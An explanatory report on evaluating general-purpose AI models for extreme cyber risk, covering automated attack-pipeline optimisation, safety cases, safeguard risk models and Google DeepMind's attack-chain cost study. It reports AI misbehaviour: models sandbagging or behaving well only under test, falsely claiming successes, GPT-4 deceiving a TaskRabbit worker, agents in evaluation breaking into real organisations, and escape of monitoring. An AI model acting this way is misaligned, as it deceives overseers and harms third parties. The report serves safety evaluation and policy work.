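# Extreme-risk evaluations of general-purpose AI models and the automated optimisation of attack pipelines

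## What an attack pipeline is and how its optimisation can be automated

An extreme-risk evaluation tests whether a general-purpose AI model could cause harm on a very large scale, and whether it would. "Model evaluation for extreme risks", the 2023 paper that proposed a framework for such tests, suggested a scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Cyberattack is one of the dangers the tests cover. It is among the easier ones to measure because testers can stage an attack, which they cannot do with an epidemic. They can build a network, have a model attack it and use a computer to check whether the break-in worked.

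An attack pipeline is the sequence of stages in a cyberattack, together with the software that carries them out. Attackers have automated parts of this work since the first computer worms. More recently, general-purpose models have become able to make decisions during an attack that used to need a skilled person, and programs have become able to run a pipeline repeatedly, compare the results and use them to revise the pipeline.

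### Models, agents and scaffolds

A general-purpose model is an AI model that is not trained for any single task and that people can use for many purposes, including harmful ones. It can write a command to run on a computer network, but separate software, called a scaffold, has to execute the command and return the result. The scaffold gives the model tools, memory and a working procedure. A model that is connected to tools in this way and acts over many steps towards a goal is called an agent.

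In *PACEbench*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe an agent they built for security testing. A language model reads the current state and chooses an action, which a router passes to a suitable tool, such as a command line or a vulnerability scanner. A memory records what has happened, and a second model condenses that record when it grows too long for the first model to read. This cycle repeats until the agent achieves its goal, signals that it has finished or reaches its limit of 80 or 150 steps.

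The scaffold can make a large difference to what a model can do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions reports that outside parties used scaffolding to get more cyber capability out of some models than pre-release testing had found. A test result therefore applies to the combination of model and scaffold that was tested. Someone who cannot retrain a model can still improve an agent by rewriting the software around the model.

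### The stages of an attack

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper from the defence company Lockheed Martin, introduced the usual division of an attack into seven stages. During reconnaissance, the attacker researches and selects targets. Weaponisation joins a malicious program to a means of exploiting a flaw, and delivery gets the combination to the target. During exploitation, the attacker's code runs, either through a software fault or because the attacker has fooled someone. Installation secures a lasting foothold, and command and control opens a channel back to the attacker. In the final stage, actions on objectives, the attacker steals data, corrupts or disables systems, or moves on to other machines in the same network.

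The seven stages describe an attack only coarsely. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, maintains a more detailed catalogue of attackers' behaviour called ATT&CK. The catalogue's section on company networks contained 15 tactics, 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques in April 2026, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Hutchins and his co-authors spoke of a chain because an attacker has to get through every stage, so a failure at any one of them stops the attack.

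Some arithmetic makes this more precise. Suppose an attack has five stages, and an agent succeeds at them with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. If success at one stage has no bearing on success at the others, the chance of completing the whole chain is the product:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.156

The agent succeeds only 15.6% of the time, although it is good at four of the five stages. Raising the weakest stage's success rate from 0.3 to 0.6 doubles the overall rate to 31.1%, while perfecting one of the 0.9 stages raises it only to 17.3%. Even perfecting all four of the other stages would raise it only to 30%, slightly less than the improvement to the weakest stage achieves. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) therefore identifies bottlenecks, the stages that present an attacker with significant hurdles,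 and concentrates its tests on them.

An attacker may also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *P*)<sup>*k*</sup>

An attack pipeline does not need to be reliable on each attempt if it can be rerun with little effort. If attempts are independent, a pipeline that succeeds 15.6% of the time has about an 81.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Repairing the weak stage raises that chance to about 97.6%.

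Real attacks, however, break the independence assumption, mostly to the attacker's disadvantage. A failed attempt can alert the defender. Hutchins and colleagues call any repetition by the attacker a liability, because the defender can learn to recognise reused tools and infrastructure. Suppose that each failure carries a 50% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out permanently. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds then falls from 81.6% to about 27%. Attempts can also fail for a shared reason. If the target has already repaired the one flaw that the agent knows how to exploit, every attempt will fail.

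Occasionally, one AI model benefits from the progress another model has already made against the same target. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND describe a case in which this saved the second model time and money.

### Help with one stage, a whole attack, a better agent

The term "AI-enabled attacks" covers several uses of AI that differ greatly in what they require of a model. The least demanding is help with a single stage of an attack. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research victims, find and exploit vulnerabilities, deceive people into granting access, write basic malware and process stolen data. In all of these uses, a person can still plan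 the attack, carry results from one stage to the next and notice when something has gone wrong.

An agent that runs the whole chain has to do those connecting jobs as well. The difference between giving advice and carrying out the work is visible even in small exercises. In an earlier RAND study, people attempted capture-the-flag tasks, in which the player must exploit a weakness in a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. They had eight hours and help from chatbots from August 2025. The help produced no statistically significant gain, and the participants almost never solved the harder tasks. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on newer models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions contained no real knowledge of security, and a person stepped in only when a process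 hung. The combined effect of the newer models and the different set-up is large, but because both changed, we can't tell how much each contributed.

Conducting an attack takes more than solving separate tasks. *CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, introduces tests built around complete scenarios. It reports that models commonly perform well on individual tasks but fail when they must put those tasks in sequence, follow an operation that branches, or recover from their own errors. By September 2026 this gap had narrowed but not closed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 individual challenges at least once and had an average success rate of 59% on complete scenarios.

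The last two figures measure different things, because repeated attempts raise the chance of succeeding at least once but not the average success rate. Liu and colleagues, for instance, count a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The agent in the example above, which fails more than five times out of six, would pass that test 57% of the time.

The change outside the laboratory is recent. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system conducting a real attack from end to end. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* has since described a swarm of agents that sustained a complete intrusion for several days and crossed several trust boundaries between systems.

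A process that improves an agent is different again, because it produces a better agent and can do so without attacking a real victim.

### The improvement loop

The process starts with an agent and a set of practice targets. A person or program proposes a change to the agent, such as different instructions, another tool, a new division of the work, or a fix for a mistake that recurs in the records of earlier runs. The changed agent runs against the targets and receives a score. The change is kept if the score improves and discarded if it doesn't, and the process repeats with another proposal. When a general-purpose model reads the records and writes the proposals, the process can run without a person.

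Developers use a closely related procedure on models themselves. Bengio and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model further by rewarding answers whose correctness can be checked, as in mathematics or programming. The loop around an agent can instead change only the scaffold, which takes far fewer resources than changing the model.

The optimisation loop needs a score that is both automatic and correct. If a person has to mark each attempt, the loop can run only as fast as that person works. Models sometimes claim successes that never happened, so a loop that relied on an agent's own report would end up selecting agents that are good at claiming success. Capture-the-flag tasks avoid this problem by requiring the agent to produce a flag. In the tests that Liu and colleagues built, the system generates a new flag for each exploit and puts it where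 only a successful intruder could read it, so producing the flag proves that the agent has broken in.

Even if every run is scored correctly, a comparison based on too few runs can mislead. In the example, one version of the agent succeeds 15.6% of the time and the other 31.1%. If each gets ten runs, the better version ties or loses in about 28% of comparisons, and the loop discards a real improvement. With a hundred runs each, which reliable automatic scoring makes practical, this happens less than 1% of the time.

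Attempts still cost money, and the main control on the cost is the token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write in one attempt. The text is counted in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimates that one attempt with 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's models and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model whose parameters anyone can download. At those prices, two hundred attempts, enough for one good comparison, would cost about $17,000 with either Anthropic model and $240 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. The budget also affects what a test finds, so a score is hard to interpret without it. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model was still making progress at the limit of 100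 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Those AISI attempts took place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which an agent can attempt a whole attack. Besides being realistic, a range suits an improvement loop because it allows partial progress to be scored. AISI counts how many steps of the attack a model completes, so an agent that used to stall at the sixth step and now stalls at the ninth has improved its score. If agents earned credit only for finishing, a weak agent would score zero before and after most changes, and the loop would have no basis for selecting among them.

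A loop improves whatever its practice targets reward. Liu and colleagues criticise ordinary capture-the-flag tasks because the agent knows that the machine has a weakness, which a real attacker would have to find out. Their own tests mix vulnerable machines with properly maintained ones. AISI's ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts, so a loop running on such a range would keep a method that triggers alerts as readily as one that doesn't. The formula for repeated attempts comes close to being true only on such a range, because failure there has no consequences for the attacker. Gains made on the range may shrink considerably against a monitored network.

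### The same tools in defenders' hands

Companies have long paid penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it, and Liu and her colleagues modelled their agent on these testers. When such an agent finds a way in, the owner learns what to repair. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) pairs an offensive use of AI with a defensive one at each stage of the attack chain. For example, defenders can continuously map their own network to counter reconnaissance, or automatically write repairs to counter weaponisation. An improvement loop can also be used for defence, scored on the flaws it finds and the repairs that hold. Bengio and colleagues note that in a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, along with some that they had not planted.

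It is uncertain how far this evens things out between attackers and defenders. A hospital or a power company must be confident that a security tool will not break anything before using it on working systems, but Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to assure the quality of such tools. Attackers can do without that assurance. The NCSC expected a divide between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and a large proportion that do not. The tests described so far can hardly settle the question, because they measure only attackers. Sperisen and colleagues want evaluations that include defenders who can detect and respond to an attack, though they concede that these would be much more complex and expensive to build.

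## The 2023 framework for extreme-risk evaluation

By May 2023 developers were testing their models for bias, truthfulness and toxic language, but very few tests covered the ability to cause a catastrophe. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding such tests and basing decisions about training and release on the results. About half of its 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, and the others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes. The Alignment Research Center had already tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4's skill in cyber operations.

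### Whether a model can cause harm, and whether it would

Besides mass deaths and enormous financial damage, Shevlane and colleagues count severe social and political disruption as extreme harm. Their examples include a war between states, a significant erosion of public discourse and the widespread disempowerment of publics and governments. This part of the definition is harder to apply because there is no agreed measure of the quality of public discourse. Shevlane and colleagues exclude harm from models that do an important job badly, which ordinary accuracy tests can often catch, and harm that depends mainly on wider social and economic forces.

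A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable extreme harm, such as breaking into a power company's network. An alignment evaluation tests whether the model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, for instance by breaking into that network when its operator only asked for a list of the machines on it. Alignment is harder to test because good behaviour has to hold across every situation the model might meet, whereas a single success proves a capability. A model may say that it does not object to being shut down and still resist when it gets a real chance.

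The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities. A model capable of cyber-offence can discover vulnerabilities in hardware, software or data and write code to exploit them. Once inside a system or network, it makes effective decisions and evades both human defenders and automatic detection while keeping to a specific objective. If programmers use it as a coding assistant, it can insert subtle bugs into their code for later exploitation. The other eight capabilities are:

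- Deception: telling believable lies, predicting their effect on people and keeping track of what to withhold.
- Persuasion and manipulation: changing people's beliefs, even towards falsehoods, and getting people to do things they otherwise would not do.
- Political strategy: the planning and social understanding needed to gain and use political influence.
- Weapons acquisition: gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones.
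- Long-horizon planning: making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles and unfamiliar settings.
- AI development: building new AI systems, or adapting existing ones to do better at tasks relevant to extreme risks.
- Situational awareness: telling training, evaluation and deployment apart, and having knowledge about itself and its surroundings.
- Self-proliferation: breaking out of its local environment, exploiting gaps in monitoring, earning money and using it to run many other AI systems.

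An automated cyberattack can draw on several of these capabilities at once. Tricking an employee into opening a file takes deception, and carrying an operation from one stage to the next takes long-horizon planning, the weakness that Irregular found. A model that rewrites another agent's scaffold to make it a better attacker is doing a form of AI development. A test of cyber-offence alone could miss these other capabilities. The model also does not need every capability itself, since users, hired workers or other AI systems can provide a missing one.

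Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. Good behaviour so far doesn't change this classification, though it matters for deployment. To deploy a highly dangerous model, a developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment. Alignment tests should look for long-term goals that nobody gave the model, attempts to gain power, resistance to shutdown and collusion with other AI systems. They should also check whether the model resists malicious users' attempts to use its dangerous capabilities.

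### From test results to decisions

The framework assigns evaluation to three groups. The developer's own researchers know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Outside researchers explore it, probably by sending it requests over the internet, and independent auditors judge whether it is safe to release. The 2023 paper described this outside capacity as underdeveloped. Companies have since relied on it more, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. It proposes three levels of access, from only sending requests, with minimal information about the model, to full access to its internals. With more access, evaluators are less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but security problems also arise.

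Under the framework, testing starts before training, when the developer evaluates weaker models, either older ones or small experimental ones, to try to forecast what the planned training run will produce. Researchers can repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. A sufficiently worrying result should delay or pause training. The developer can then study how the problem arose, change the data, training tasks or model design, or settle for a smaller model. Because a pause is expensive, developers should have other work ready for the idle computers and avoid promising customers or investors a release date. Under mature regulation, a risky training run could require approval from an outside auditor or regulator.

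Before release, the developer uses the results to decide whether to deploy the model and with what restrictions. It can hold the model back, admit fewer users, withhold tools, limit how many actions the model may take in a row, monitor its outputs more closely or offer a weaker version. Even a narrow release could pose an extreme risk if the model is capable enough and poorly aligned. The paper suggests that regulators or the industry set a minimum period for testing, including testing by outsiders.

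The developer releases the model gradually, starting on a small scale and widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. Testing continues because users find unforeseen applications and ways of prompting, and the developer may retrain the model or connect it to more tools. Ideally the developer reviews the deployment continuously and can restrict or end it at any time. This requires control over access, which a developer gives up by releasing an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

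Shevlane and colleagues also consider a company's internal use of its own models. A model that writes code for AI researchers could plant vulnerabilities in the company's software before any customer has used the model. The company could therefore need to test both capability and alignment before deploying a model internally.

The developer also has to report worrying results to other developers and regulators, open its risk assessments to criticism before release, publish scientific findings and demonstrate dangerous behaviour to policymakers. Its security measures have to address threats from employees, outside users, hostile states and the model itself. They include mock attacks on the company's infrastructure, tight control of the model's network access and a way to stop its actions quickly.

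### Testing a model as an attacker would use it

Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues want evaluators to reveal latent capabilities through better prompts or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples). They also want evaluators to test models with and without external tools, and to search deliberately for cases where a model produces worrying results.

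For attack automation, this means building a good attack agent and then improving it through the same loop an attacker would use. An evaluator who stops early makes the model look safer than it is. This is why *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about only the configuration tested.

Safeguards, the measures that limit misuse of a deployed model, can also hide its capabilities, since a model that refuses to attack a practice network may still be able to do it. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends that developers report results from before and after they add safeguards. The results from before indicate what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards.

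But the better evaluators do this job, the more material they produce that an attacker would want. Shevlane and colleagues name four kinds of hazardous material. Published results can reveal that a new kind of attack is possible, which may be enough to prompt others to work on it. Other people can train their own models on evaluation datasets. Elicitation techniques may work on similar models, and a model that researchers have deliberately made dangerous is itself a hazard. Shevlane and colleagues urge particular caution over techniques that took creativity, expert knowledge or lengthy experimentation to develop. A well-optimised attack scaffold probably took all three.

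Evaluators therefore have to describe their elicitation in enough detail for others to judge it, without revealing the method. They can partly do this by publishing the model, the token budget, the number of attempts and the general types of tools, while showing the scaffold only to trusted reviewers. Readers couldn't repeat the experiment, but they would at least learn how hard the testers had tried.

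Evaluation has other hazards. A company that learns of a competitor's strong results may rush its own release and spend less time on safety. Developers may also train their models to pass known tests, by accident or on purpose. The paper compares deliberate training of this kind to the Volkswagen emissions scandal and suggests keeping some tests private. A test can also do harm while it runs. During GPT-4's evaluation, the testers used the model to generate deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In 2026, agents under evaluation broke into the systems of real organisations.

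### Arguing that the model is unable to cause the harm

Test results alone can't show whether a release is acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies in fields such as nuclear energy, aviation and railways already write them. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) expect AI developers to argue first that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, then that control measures would prevent one, and later that the model is trustworthy. For the most powerful systems, people might have to defer to the judgement of AI advisers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the inability and control arguments to misuse.

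Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through the inability argument for cyberattacks. They break down the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into testable claims. The developer first picks risk models, each combining an attacker, a type of attack and a target. It has to cover at least the easiest ones, since they reason that a model unable to help there is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. In the main example, a technical person without security expertise wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure.

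Nobody can test this on a real power grid, so the developer needs proxy tasks that are practical to run and whose results track the real ability. The template uses one set of capture-the-flag tasks for finding vulnerabilities and another for exploiting them. The claim fails if the model raises the non-expert's performance to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next most capable type of attacker. To set that level, evaluators need to know how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model, preferably from experiments.

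The developer then has to show that it tested the model properly. Some tests let an agent work alone or with human oversight, while others measure how much the model helps a person. If the attacker is sophisticated, elicitation has to continue until evaluators see no more spurious failures and further revisions to the prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning bring little improvement. Independent reviewers should see a report of this work and the records of individual runs.

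Nobody can list every kind of attack that AI might make possible, so for novel attacks the template relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the model offline quickly.

Goemans and colleagues also list ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly. A state may have a private collection of vulnerabilities that makes better training data than anything the evaluators have. A new attack may do its damage before anyone notices, and a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. Goemans and colleagues propose outside review and cautious thresholds for some of these problems but leave others open.

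In cybersecurity, the newest models are making this argument very hard to defend. If a coding agent solved all of a developer's proxy tasks, as one did with RAND's, the developer could not claim that its model gives a non-expert no significant help.

### Arguing that safeguards prevent the harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the inability argument has failed because the model could meaningfully help a novice, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. In its example, the developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, checks users' identities, bans suspicious accounts and runs misuse classifiers, separate programs that detect and block harmful requests or answers. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks (ways of getting past these protections) and updates the system against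 new ones every day.

To test the safeguards, experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes. The red team's members should be more skilled than the novices they stand in for and have at least the same resources. They earn large sums if they succeed, and they own no shares in the company, since shares might tempt them to fail.

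The next step turns that time into an estimate of risk. The expected damage per year is

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from one success. The function *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend on an attempt, and *p*(*t*) is their chance of success after spending time *t*. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world without any such model. The difference, called uplift, is the model's contribution to the risk.

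Safeguards lower the risk by using up an attacker's time. If an attacker needs *r* answers and could normally get *Q* a day, the work takes *r*/*Q* days. Safeguards add the time needed to evade them, *E*(*r*), so the attacker reaches the same chance of success only after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days.

Suppose that 50 people make an attempt each year and that each success does $1 billion of damage. Anyone who gets 100 answers has a 10% chance of success, and anyone who gives up earlier has none. An unprotected model provides five answers a day, so getting 100 takes 20 days. If 40 of the 50 people are willing to work that long, four successes are expected each year, causing $4 billion of damage. If safeguards add 60 days and only five people are willing to work for 80, the expected damage falls to $500 million. If two people would have worked for the 150 days needed without AI help, $200 million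 of damage would be expected even without the model. The model's uplift is then $300 million a year with safeguards and $3.8 billion without them, and the developer still has to say how much is acceptable.

A widely shared jailbreak that works on every request could cut the extra 60 days to almost nothing. The red team therefore keeps working after release, and the developer commits to fixing any dangerous weakness within a month or, if necessary, restricting access. In the authors' simulation of such a jailbreak, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, but this result depends on example figures and assumes that attackers need at least two weeks. The authors acknowledge that the method is hard to justify for harms that happen quickly, need few requests or can be caused in many ways.

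Automated cyberattacks can have all of these features. An agent can do in an hour what would take a novice weeks, so a monthly response would be far too slow. The model also assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, whereas an attack pipeline can repeat attempts with little effort. Clymer and his co-authors call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, though they think an uncertain estimate is generally better than none. To make the calculation, a developer at least has to state how much delay its safeguards cause and whom that delay is supposed to stop.

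### What a good result can prove

Shevlane and colleagues warned that models can have capabilities nobody has noticed. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) go further in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, arguing that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them given several attempts. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are still not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

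Part of the difficulty is statistical. If an agent fails all of a hundred independent attempts, its true success rate could still be 2.9% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker making another hundred attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't show what a better scaffold could achieve.

The usual reply, which *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* also makes, is to treat results as lower bounds and leave a conservative safety margin. That is sensible, but it is hard to see what margin would have covered a rise from 5% to 100%. Barnett and Thiergart offer a better reply to their own objection, at least for misuse. Evaluators only need to find more of a model's capabilities than an attacker could. They may have access to a version without safety training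 and permission to fine-tune it, which outsiders lack. This could be enough against amateurs, but perhaps not against a state, and the advantage largely disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's parameters. Evaluators who report a reassuring result therefore need to specify which attackers it applies to.

Forecasts are weaker still. Shevlane and colleagues hoped to use small models to predict what larger ones would do, but noted that some capabilities emerge only at greater scale. Developers try to allow for this by testing for early signs. A speaker in *Dangerous Capability Evals* describes tests that should trigger before a capability becomes exploitable, leaving time to add protections. Barnett and Thiergart object that this interval is not guaranteed, because the warning sign and the dangerous capability could appear together. They accept that thorough testing of the finished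 model could still catch the danger before outsiders misuse it. But that testing might come too late for a misaligned model, which could do harm during training or internal use.

Misalignment also undermines the tests. Shevlane and colleagues recognised that a model aware of its situation might behave well only while under evaluation, and models have since shown that they can recognise tests. A model might hide a capability by underperforming, and *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that capability evaluations assume the model is doing its best. Fine-tuning can sometimes expose a hidden skill, but it needs examples of success, which nobody has for a type of attack humans have yet to discover. Testers can also give a model an apparently unobserved opportunity to do harm. A model that takes it is misaligned, but testers learn much less from one that doesn't.

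A commenter on the forum page *DeepMind model evaluation for extreme risks* would give up on alignment evaluations for now, though they think the 2023 paper has aged well in other respects. Until better methods exist, they would assume that capable models are misaligned and rely on control measures. This approach is cautious and fits the paper's own rule for classifying models. But a developer relying on control still has to show that the model can't evade the controls, and a model that hides its abilities could spoil that test too.

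Another objection is that evaluators who test a model are looking in the wrong place. In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that the risk of misuse depends mostly on context. A phishing email can look like any other email about an urgent deadline. The malicious part is the linked page or attachment, which the model that wrote the email may have no access to. They would put most defences outside the model, for example in email scanners. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a writer who signs as Cullen agrees that some protections belong in the surrounding system but argues that others work best in the model. Shevlane and colleagues had already listed factors outside the AI system among the limits of evaluation and called for tests of both models and the settings in which people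 use them.

Narayanan and Kapoor still want testing to give early warning of what attackers could do, including whether AI can automate a complete attack chain. They say this may require better offensive pipelines. They would have third parties lead the work, because developers have a reason to avoid this testing: a developer that builds a powerful attack pipeline from its own model may have to admit that it is knowingly releasing something useful to attackers.

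The argument about context is stronger for a single email than for an agent that carries out an entire intrusion. The agent has access to the target, the commands and the stolen data, so its safeguards can use much more information. That information still may not show whether the network's owner has authorised the attack, because a penetration tester and a criminal can give the agent the same instructions.

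## Google DeepMind's attack-chain study and the record of real attacks

Shevlane and colleagues asked developers to test models for cyber-offence, but they did not say which parts of an attack deserve the most attention. In March 2025, Rodriguez and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed choosing them by the time and money they take. They pointed out that a security team can't learn what to change from a model's high score on a hacking puzzle. It would be more useful to know which stages AI is making faster or cheaper, because the time and money those stages take have kept many attackers out. Finding a previously unknown vulnerability, for instance, can take an expert months.

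Rodriguez and colleagues want to track the cost of a basket of typical cyberattacks as AI models improve. They compare this to measuring inflation by tracking the price of a basket of ordinary goods.

### Choosing the attacks

To assemble their basket of attack chains, Google DeepMind's researchers started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's Threat Intelligence Group. The attempts involved over 20 countries, and many were mundane, such as asking about published vulnerabilities, seeking help with a script or trying to make a fraudulent business email more persuasive. The researchers also used detailed records of break-ins from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and a public database of major incidents.

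From this material they selected seven types of attack that are common, do serious damage and could benefit from AI. Phishing tricks people into giving up access. Malware includes ransomware, trojans and worms. A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a service, and a man-in-the-middle attack intercepts communications. SQL injection gains access to the database behind a website, and cross-site scripting runs malicious code in the browsers of a website's visitors. A zero-day attack exploits a vulnerability that defenders don't yet know about. These types overlap; for instance, the phishing examples include a 2024 ransomware attack on the lender LoanDepot.

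### Finding the expensive stages

Rodriguez and colleagues then looked for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that take at least 10% of the resources an attack needs. They drew up a first list from Mandiant's records. To check it, they chose 13 high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. They asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate the cost of repeating each stage, assuming that a Google specialist of median skill did the work without AI.

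The experts estimated the working days and direct expenses for each stage, then commented on one another's estimates. The researchers converted the days into money using a salary of $500,000.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
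| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

With only 13 attacks, a single case can distort an average. Without SolarWinds, the average cost of the actions on objectives stage falls from $525,000 to $16,500. The finding that weaponisation is a bottleneck is safer, since it was one in nine of the 13 attacks.

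Because these shares are unequal, a model's average score can mislead. Suppose one model cuts the cost of each of the four cheapest stages by 90% and doesn't help with the other three. Its average saving over the seven stages is 51%, but the whole attack becomes only about 25% cheaper. Another model that cuts only the cost of weaponisation, also by 90%, has an average saving of just 13% but makes the attack about 32% cheaper.

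The benefit of help at one bottleneck is limited. Even if weaponisation cost nothing, about 64% of the expense would remain, and another stage would become the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore plan to keep updating their analysis as models improve.

The estimates also assume an attacker who already has a Google specialist's skills. A beginner may be unable to exploit a vulnerability no matter how many days they spend on it, so help with exploitation could matter far more to them than exploitation's 9.8% share of an expert's costs suggests.

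### Testing Gemini at the bottlenecks

Ideally, a test would measure how much easier a model makes it to get through a bottleneck. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring the time the model saves, how reliably it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the work against other targets. Their own trial used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from the private library of Pattern Labs, a company that tests AI models. A model is less likely to have seen private challenges than public ones during training. Some of the challenges required the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, and others required it to avoid detection or attack a simulated network.

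An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (avoiding discovery and identification), 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. It often made syntax errors, fell back on generic strategies or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea. The researchers concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

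That score is out of date, and few people would now use Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge what attackers can do. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 out of 22 of Irregular's individual challenges, but those were different tasks, so the two results can't give a rate of progress. The trial's elicitation was also limited. Gemini could run only 30 commands per challenge, whereas Liu and colleagues allowed their agent 80 or 150 steps.

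Even the differences between skills may partly reflect the test format. The researchers suspect that Gemini did better at operational security because those challenges depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands.

The final step turns the results into priorities for defenders. Rodriguez and colleagues wanted to give each model a "cost differential score" that summarised how much it could lower the cost of attacks. They instead published success rates and a heat map of potential savings, so the study does not establish how many days or dollars Gemini would save attackers.

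The success rates can still help defenders decide where to look. Evasion skills are most useful to an intruder who is already inside a network, so defenders have reason to get better at detecting lasting footholds and hidden communication channels. Security teams can imitate an attacker who uses AI at the stages where it helps most, then measure how much harder a proposed defence would make the attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also advises companies to look for bottlenecks where AI could help attackers.

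### Google's cyber threshold

Google uses similar reasoning to decide when a model needs stronger protection. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it worked with experts to estimate the cost of each step in several high-impact attacks, and considered whether foreseeable advances in AI could substantially reduce those costs. It cites Rodriguez and colleagues for related work.

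Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in April 2026, calls its capability threshold for cyberattacks "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches this level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The definition contains no test score or sum of money, so Google has to use judgement in applying it.

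An earlier alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google assesses the model more closely and prepares a response. The response may include changing the threshold if Google decides that the critical level is still distant and the risk is acceptable.

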